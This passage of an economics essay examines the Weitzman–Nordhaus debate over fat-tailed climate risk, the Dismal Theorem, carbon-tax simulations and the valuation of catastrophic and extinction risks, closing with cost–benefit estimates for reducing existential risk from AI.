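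| Concentration and fit | Pareto | Normal |
|---|---|---|
| 560 ppm, Weitzman's fit | 1.4% | 7 in ten million |
| 560 ppm, 2021 figures | 0.2% | 4 in a billion |
| 800 ppm, Weitzman's fit | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| 800 ppm, 2021 figures | 1.4% | 0.15% |

At 560 ppm, the 2021 figures make the Pareto probability of 10°C of warming about six times smaller, but raise its ratio to the probability under a normal distribution from twenty thousand to half a million. At 800 ppm, the two probabilities differ only by a factor of nine, because 10°C of warming would require a sensitivity of only 6.6°C, which isn't very far into the tail. The choice of distribution therefore matters most when concentrations are low. At high concentrations, even the thin-tailed normal distribution gives 10°C of warming a probability that few people would accept as the risk of a plane crash.

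Scientists could also be too confident about the middle of the distribution. *New priorities for climate science and climate economics in the 2020s* warns that predictions based on a limited set of models and observations are likely to understate the uncertainty. The IPCC was less confident in the 5°C upper end of its range than in the other bounds, and said it could not rule out higher values.

### Limits on temperature and limits on loss

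Nordhaus thinks that ice cores can rule out the highest values. The Vostok core from Antarctica records temperature and carbon dioxide over 400,000 years. The two rise and fall together, partly because carbon dioxide warms the planet and partly because warming releases carbon dioxide. Let α be the effect of log carbon dioxide on temperature, γ the effect of temperature on log carbon dioxide, and σ_u² and σ_ε² the variances of independent shocks to temperature and to carbon dioxide. A simple regression of temperature on log carbon dioxide then gives, on average:

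α + γσ_u²(1 − αγ)/(σ_ε² + γ²σ_u²)

The second term is positive as long as the feedback is positive and the climate is stable (αγ < 1). The regression therefore overstates α, so its result can serve as an upper bound. Nordhaus estimates 12.95°C per doubling of CO2 at Vostok, or 10.8°C for the planet after correcting for stronger warming near the poles. He suggests cutting off the distribution at about 12°C.

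The algebra is sound and 12°C is a reasonable working limit, but the bound assumes that the climate will respond in the future as it did during the ice ages. According to Weitzman, carbon dioxide never went above 300 ppm in 800,000 years of ice-core records, so a doubling to 560 ppm is far outside the evidence. A store of carbon that stayed frozen throughout that period would not show up in the regression.

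Christopher Costello and colleagues (2010) showed in *Bounded Uncertainty and Climate Change Economics* that expected marginal utility is finite if temperature has an upper limit and a known damage function leaves some consumption at that limit, because marginal utility then has a maximum too. The limit doesn't have to be low. Conte and Kelly report that the amount worth paying to eliminate all climate damage in their model stays between 3 and 5 percent of consumption for any temperature limit from 20 to 50°C.

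This answer to Weitzman's charge that such limits only replace infinity with an arbitrary number depends on mild damages. The model assumes that 11°C of warming would reduce output by 20 percent. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber estimated in 2010 that at 11 to 12°C, more than half of today's population would live in places where heat could kill a resting person within hours at least once a year. With higher damages, more risk aversion and a limit of 45°C, Conte and Kelly put the amount worth paying at about 10 percent. They also describe a model with both a maximum temperature and a minimum level of consumption. Once the minimum takes effect, the temperature limit no longer matters. People should then pay 10 percent of consumption if the minimum is 0.5 percent of today's level, and 99 percent if it is a ten-millionth of today's level.

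Before Costello and colleagues published, Weitzman had made the general point that a limit on temperature doesn't limit the loss of welfare. In his 2009 paper, log consumption falls in proportion to warming, Y = G − γT, where G is growth without warming and γ now stands for the damage per degree. If T can't exceed 12°C but γ is uncertain and its distribution has a power-law upper tail, then Y has a power-law lower tail and E[M] is infinite. Keeping E[M] finite also requires a limit on γ or a thin enough upper tail for it.

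Ice cores can't provide that limit, because they don't show how an industrial economy would cope with 12°C of warming. Conte and Kelly conclude that existing studies don't establish whether the distribution of consumption has a thin or fat tail. Better estimates of climate sensitivity have made extreme warming look less likely since 2009, but they don't measure how much consumption would be left if it happened.

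## When extreme outcomes should change a decision

Even a well-measured tail matters only if it changes what people should do. In his 2010 draft, Nordhaus tests this by asking how much a decision changes as it takes rarer outcomes into account. His example is a building code near an earthquake fault. Planners first consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance each year, and conclude that nobody should build within 100 meters of the fault. They then repeat the analysis with lower probability cutoffs. The distances for strong tail dominance below are Nordhaus's, and the rest are invented to fit his descriptions.

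| Rarest earthquake considered (chance per year) | Tail irrelevance | Weak tail dominance | Strong tail dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 m | 100 m | 100 m |
| 0.1% | 100 m | 150 m | 200 m |
| 0.01% | 100 m | 175 m | 400 m |
| 0.001% | 100 m | 188 m | 1,000 m |

Under tail irrelevance, rarer earthquakes do more damage, but not enough to justify a new rule. Under weak tail dominance, the distance eventually settles near 200 meters, so stopping at the first cutoff would be a serious mistake, but planners could discover it by looking further. Under strong tail dominance, which is the case the Dismal Theorem describes, there is no best distance because each new cutoff changes the answer.

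Nordhaus and Weitzman argued mostly about strong tail dominance, but weak tail dominance can be enough to change a policy. Quiggin's *The importance of 'extremely unlikely' events* shows this for climate change without a fat tail or an unlimited loss. Suppose that climate sensitivity in the worst tenth of cases is twice the median. If damage grows with the square of warming, an extra ton of carbon dioxide then does four times as much harm as in the median case. If people are also poor enough for marginal utility to double, the harm is eight times as large. If the other nine-tenths of cases are counted at the median, the worst tenth contributes 0.8 out of 1.7, or 47 percent, of the expected harm. A carbon price based on the median alone would be about 59 percent of what it should be.

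### What a policy changes

Nordhaus also points out that Weitzman's proof contains no policies. It gives the value of a guaranteed unit of consumption in a dangerous future, whereas cost–benefit analysis compares the futures that different policies would produce. If Z is the strength of a policy and V(Z) is the resulting expected welfare, the best policy normally satisfies V′(Z) = 0. This condition depends on how expected welfare changes with the policy, and that change can be finite even when the expected loss is infinite.

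Suppose that a catastrophe could cause a welfare loss of 1, 10, 100 and so on without end, with probabilities of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and so on. Each size of loss adds 0.1 to the expected loss, so the total is infinite. Subtracting one infinite total from another gives no answer, but it is still possible to compare policies size by size:

| Policy | Reduction in expected loss |
|---|---|
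| Prevent only the losses of 1 and 10 | 0.2 |
| Cut the first probability by a half, the second by a quarter, the third by an eighth, and so on | 0.1 |
| Halve every probability | Infinite |

The first policy is worth adopting if it costs 0.15. If it costs 0.3 and nothing else is available, doing nothing is best, although the expected loss is infinite with or without the policy. Only the third policy could justify an unlimited cost. A policy that makes every catastrophe less likely, as the second does, can still have a small finite value.

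Nordhaus is right that the theorem by itself doesn't determine a policy. But in his own draft equation, climate change lowers log consumption by (1 − Z)μ, where Z is the share of climate change prevented and μ is an uncertain damage multiplier with a Student-t distribution. Any Z below 1 shrinks the damage but leaves it with the same kind of tail. With η above 1, expected utility therefore stays at minus infinity unless climate change is prevented completely.

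Policies that thin the tail can do better. Millner's condition for finite expected utility may require society to keep carbon dioxide below double its preindustrial level. Millner also considers the case in which expected utility is infinitely negative however much society spends. One can then cap the temperature used in the calculation, find the best policy, and repeat with higher and higher caps. If spending thins the tail and the best policy converges as the cap rises, it converges to spending everything.

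That conclusion leaves out the harm such a policy would do to people. Hwang, Reynès and Tol (2011), in *Climate Policy Under Fat-Tailed Risk*, argue that ending the use of fossil fuels within 50 days would cause widespread starvation, because farms and food transport depend on them. The harm from extremely fast emission cuts could therefore be unlimited too, and one could use Weitzman's argument to oppose them. The theorem can't show which option is better when both carry unlimited expected harm. Weitzman himself asks how to weigh the fat tail of climate change against those of proposed remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

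### Time to correct course

A society can also change its climate policy as it learns. According to Chicago Policy Review, Nordhaus's 2011 article says he expects people to learn enough about their effect on the climate, and early enough, to avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman agrees that "wait and see" would be sensible if carbon dioxide left the air as quickly as sulfur dioxide does, but he objects that carbon dioxide stays there for centuries.

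In his 2011 article, Weitzman uses figures from Susan Solomon and colleagues for what would happen if all emissions suddenly stopped. Carbon dioxide would fall from a peak of 800 ppm to about 650 ppm after a century and 500 ppm after a thousand years. If climate sensitivity were 6.6°C, these three concentrations would eventually produce about 10, 8 and 5.5°C of warming. People who discovered the danger at 800 ppm could not restore a safe climate even by cutting emissions to zero overnight.

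The slow pace of warming supports both sides of the argument. Weitzman accepts that 10°C of warming would probably take several centuries, because the oceans must first absorb so much heat. By then the concentration of greenhouse gases would have fallen, so late action could still avoid the highest temperatures. But heat stored in the oceans might release methane from the seabed, which further emission cuts could not prevent. Weitzman wants research on reflecting sunlight to cool the planet in an emergency, though he warns that this "has its own fat-tailed problems".

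He also acknowledges that acting early may lead to investments in clean energy that turn out to be unnecessary, and that society could not fully recover the money. He calls learning an unresolved issue that could in principle decide the whole debate. With the invented losses above, if learning allowed people to stop nine in ten catastrophes of every size, a finite expected loss would fall by 90 percent, but an infinite one would remain infinite. To make it finite, people would have to become steadily better at stopping catastrophes as the catastrophes became larger. This is more plausible for a slow rise in temperature than for a threshold that nobody can see in advance.

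### Fat tails in climate models

Economists have tried to measure the effect of the tail with models that include the cost of cutting emissions. Hwang, Reynès and Tol used DICE with 1,000 possible values of climate sensitivity, from 0 to 25°C, and looked for the single policy with the highest expected welfare across all of them. Many earlier studies had found the best policy for each value separately, as if people already knew the true climate sensitivity.

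They then widened the distribution step by step and tracked how the optimal carbon tax changed. They would have taken an accelerating rise as a sign that the tax had no limit, but the rise didn't accelerate. The result held in seven further sets of tests, including ones with different damages and a different η. Raising the maximum climate sensitivity to 500°C hardly changed the main findings.

This is good evidence that great uncertainty about the climate doesn't automatically justify an extreme tax. It is weaker evidence that the tax has a ceiling, because a curve can keep flattening and still rise forever, as a square root does. The method allows the model to drop up to 1 percent of the total probability and rescale the rest, which is a large omission when the disputed outcomes have a probability of roughly 1 percent. The model also leaves out learning, so it can't settle the disagreement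 about waiting.

In *Climate policy under fat-tailed risk*, Anthoff and Tol used a different model, FUND. With η = 1 and a 1 percent annual discount for impatience, the tax with the highest expected welfare was $120 per ton of carbon in 2010, or about $33 per ton of carbon dioxide. But they found evidence that the distribution of welfare may have a fat tail. If so, the $120 figure should be treated with caution, because any finite number of simulation runs has a finite average, even when the true expected value is infinite. With the invented losses above, a thousand runs would typically give an average loss of very roughly 0.3, and a million runs roughly 0.6, but neither average would show that the true expected loss is infinite.

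In 2009, Weitzman advised modelers to sample the worst cases far more heavily than their probabilities alone would suggest, down to outcomes in which people have 1 percent of today's consumption or less. He also claimed that structural uncertainty could easily matter more than the choice of discount rate. Dietz (2011), in *High impact, low probability*, tested that claim by giving both climate sensitivity and economic costs fat-tailed distributions. Welfare depended strongly on the tails, as Weitzman expected, but the discount for impatience still mattered under some plausible assumptions.

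In *Fat-tailed risk about climate change and climate policy*, Hwang, Tol and Hofkes explain why a fat tail in a climate variable need not produce an unlimited carbon tax. They find that controlling emissions can prevent strong tail dominance if, for example, warming is limited, damages are low, risk aversion is low or the utility function is bounded. Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree about most of these conditions, so the simulations narrow their dispute but don't resolve it.

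### The other catastrophes

Other things besides climate change could ruin civilization. Nordhaus objected that anyone who accepted the Dismal Theorem would "dissolve in a sea of anxiety" over an infinite number of infinitely bad possibilities. His 2010 draft mentions asteroids and "robotic enslavement" alongside more ordinary dangers such as earthquakes and financial crises.

Weitzman called the remark "rhetorical excess". He counted only about half a dozen serious threats comparable to climate change: biotechnology, nanotechnology, asteroids, pandemics, runaway computer systems, nuclear proliferation and strangelets, which are hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. He wrote that each might deserve its own rough estimate of probabilities and consequences, but that their existence was no reason to ignore climate change.

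Weitzman's 2009 paper briefly compares climate change with two other risks, genetically modified crops and asteroids. The crops worry him less because natural selection has already tried vast numbers of mutations, and modified plants are unlikely to outcompete wild ones. For asteroids, astronomers know enough about orbits and past impacts to estimate the danger. Weitzman puts the chance of a climate cataclysm within two centuries at 1 percent, which he says is roughly 10,000 times the chance of a once-in-100-million-years asteroid impact. On these figures the ratio is 5,000, and more recent estimates of climate sensitivity would lower it further, but asteroids would still be a much smaller risk.

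This is a good answer to the charge that the list never ends. But the comparison works only because Weitzman uses finite numbers. If several catastrophes each had an infinite expected loss, we couldn't use the theorem to decide which to deal with first. Comparing rough estimates for each is still cost–benefit analysis, but with very wide margins of error.

### Insurance and the burden of proof

Weitzman doesn't claim to know that the tail is fat. He argues that a policymaker who gives his model and a critic's thin-tailed model equal chances of being right should still lean toward his conclusions, because wrongly ignoring a catastrophe does far more harm than wrongly preparing for one. He compares the policymaker to a homeowner who wouldn't choose at random between two equally credible advisers if one recommended full fire insurance and the other said that such houses rarely burn down.

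The argument holds with finite numbers. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of ruin at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 10,000. With η = 2 and λ = 100, the formula for willingness to pay gives 50 percent of consumption for the first and 1 percent for the second. Giving them equal weight makes the chance of ruin 0.505 percent, which justifies paying 34 percent, well above the midpoint between the two answers. If the pessimist had only a 1 percent chance of being right, the figure would fall to 2 percent, so the result depends heavily on the pessimist's credibility. If the expected loss were infinite, that credibility would not matter, because even a one-in-a-billion chance that the pessimist was right would determine the decision.

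A homeowner's insurer pays for a new house, but as Weitzman notes, the world can't hedge against its own ruin, so "insurance" here has to mean reducing the risk. For a sense of scale, he suggests comparing the cost of doing so with the roughly 3 percent of national income that the United States then spent on a clean environment.

The two economists also disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Weitzman's 2009 paper argues that anyone who calculates expected welfare without considering structural uncertainty should be ready to explain why the tail doesn't matter. Nordhaus replies in his draft that the theorem's assumptions are too strong to reverse the burden so broadly. Weitzman accepts that his result needs several conditions at once, but thinks confidence in a thin tail is also a strong assumption. Nordhaus's 2011 article concludes that there is "no universal rule" for deciding when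 to use cost–benefit analysis.

The Dismal Theorem is about a limit, so analysts need another way to decide who must prove what about a particular risk. Nordhaus and Weitzman have in effect proposed the same test. Nordhaus's planners lower their cutoff until the building code stops changing, and Weitzman asks modelers to do much the same with consumption. An analyst who has done this and found a stable answer has met a fair burden of proof, provided that the tail probabilities have some basis. If the answer keeps changing, the analyst should report the whole range, because the result then depends mostly on the choice of cutoff.

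### Extinction as a finite loss

Human extinction is simpler to evaluate than a ruined economy in one respect, because further warming can't add to the loss once everyone is dead. If extinction has probability p and causes a finite loss L, its expected loss is pL. The shape of the tail still matters for estimating p. If 10°C of warming caused extinction, for example, a Pareto distribution could make extinction thousands of times as likely as a normal distribution would. But once p is known, the expected loss from extinction is the same whether warming stops at 12°C or 30°C. The rest of the tail matters only if some outcomes, such as lasting misery, are worse than extinction, and those outcomes need their own probabilities and losses.

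In Weitzman's model, by contrast, survivors can always become poorer, so no worst case can serve as L until someone chooses a finite λ.

The expected loss can also be infinite because of the value of future generations. Suppose the probability that at least N people will live in the future is proportional to 1/N. Each tenfold increase in N then adds the same amount to the expected number of future lives, so that number is infinite. If every life counts equally, the loss L is infinite too, and even a tiny probability p gives an infinite expected loss. The fat tail here is in the size of the future population, so better data on disasters would not make it thinner. Millner notes that Weitzman and his critics leave population out of their models, which in effect means judging a society by its average welfare. He prefers critical-level utilitarianism, which counts each life by how far its welfare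 exceeds a fixed threshold, and finds that it reduces the weight given to catastrophes.

Even a finite value on life can justify spending large sums to avoid a catastrophe. In 2011 Weitzman valued an American life at $10 million, about 200 times average annual income. If 10°C of warming would kill everyone and had a 1 in 20 chance of happening, that value implies each person should pay about ten years' income to avoid it, or a quarter of their income each year for 40 years. Weitzman says the calculation is easy to criticize, and it does apply a value based on small risks to a very large one.

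Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, uses similar values in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, artificial intelligence raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual risk of extinction for as long as people use it to grow. A year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, and extinction has a utility of zero. Society chooses the number of years, T, that gives the highest expected utility:

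With η = 1: e^(−0.01T) × (6 + 0.1T)

With η = 2: e^(−0.01T) × (7 − e^(−0.1T))

The first term is the chance of survival and the second is the utility of the survivors. With η = 1, the best choice is 40 years, which makes people 55 times as rich but carries a 33 percent risk of extinction. With η = 2, it is only four and a half years, with a risk of about 4 percent. The answers differ because log utility has no upper limit, while with η = 2 even infinite consumption would raise utility only from 6 to 7. Both answers are finite, but they depend heavily on the utility function at levels of consumption higher than anyone has experienced, much as Weitzman's results depend on it at levels near zero.

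In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones argues that if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head. The right amount to spend also depends on how much the money lowers the risk. For a wide range of assumptions, Jones finds that the right amount is at least 1 percent of GDP a year, even if future generations are given no weight.

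Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley take the same approach to catastrophes in general in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They reject the argument that governments should act for the sake of the vast number of people who might live in the far future, because it would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today. They argue that ordinary cost–benefit analysis already supports spending far more than governments do. They estimate that the United States could lower the risk of an existential catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points for less than $400 billion. For a population of 330 million, that would save 330,000 American lives on average, at about $1.2 million each. This is roughly an eighth of the $10 million per life that Jones and Weitzman use, so the spending would be worthwhile even if it achieved only an eighth of the estimated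 reduction. The reduction is the hardest number to check, because there is no record of human extinctions, prevented or not, to test it against.
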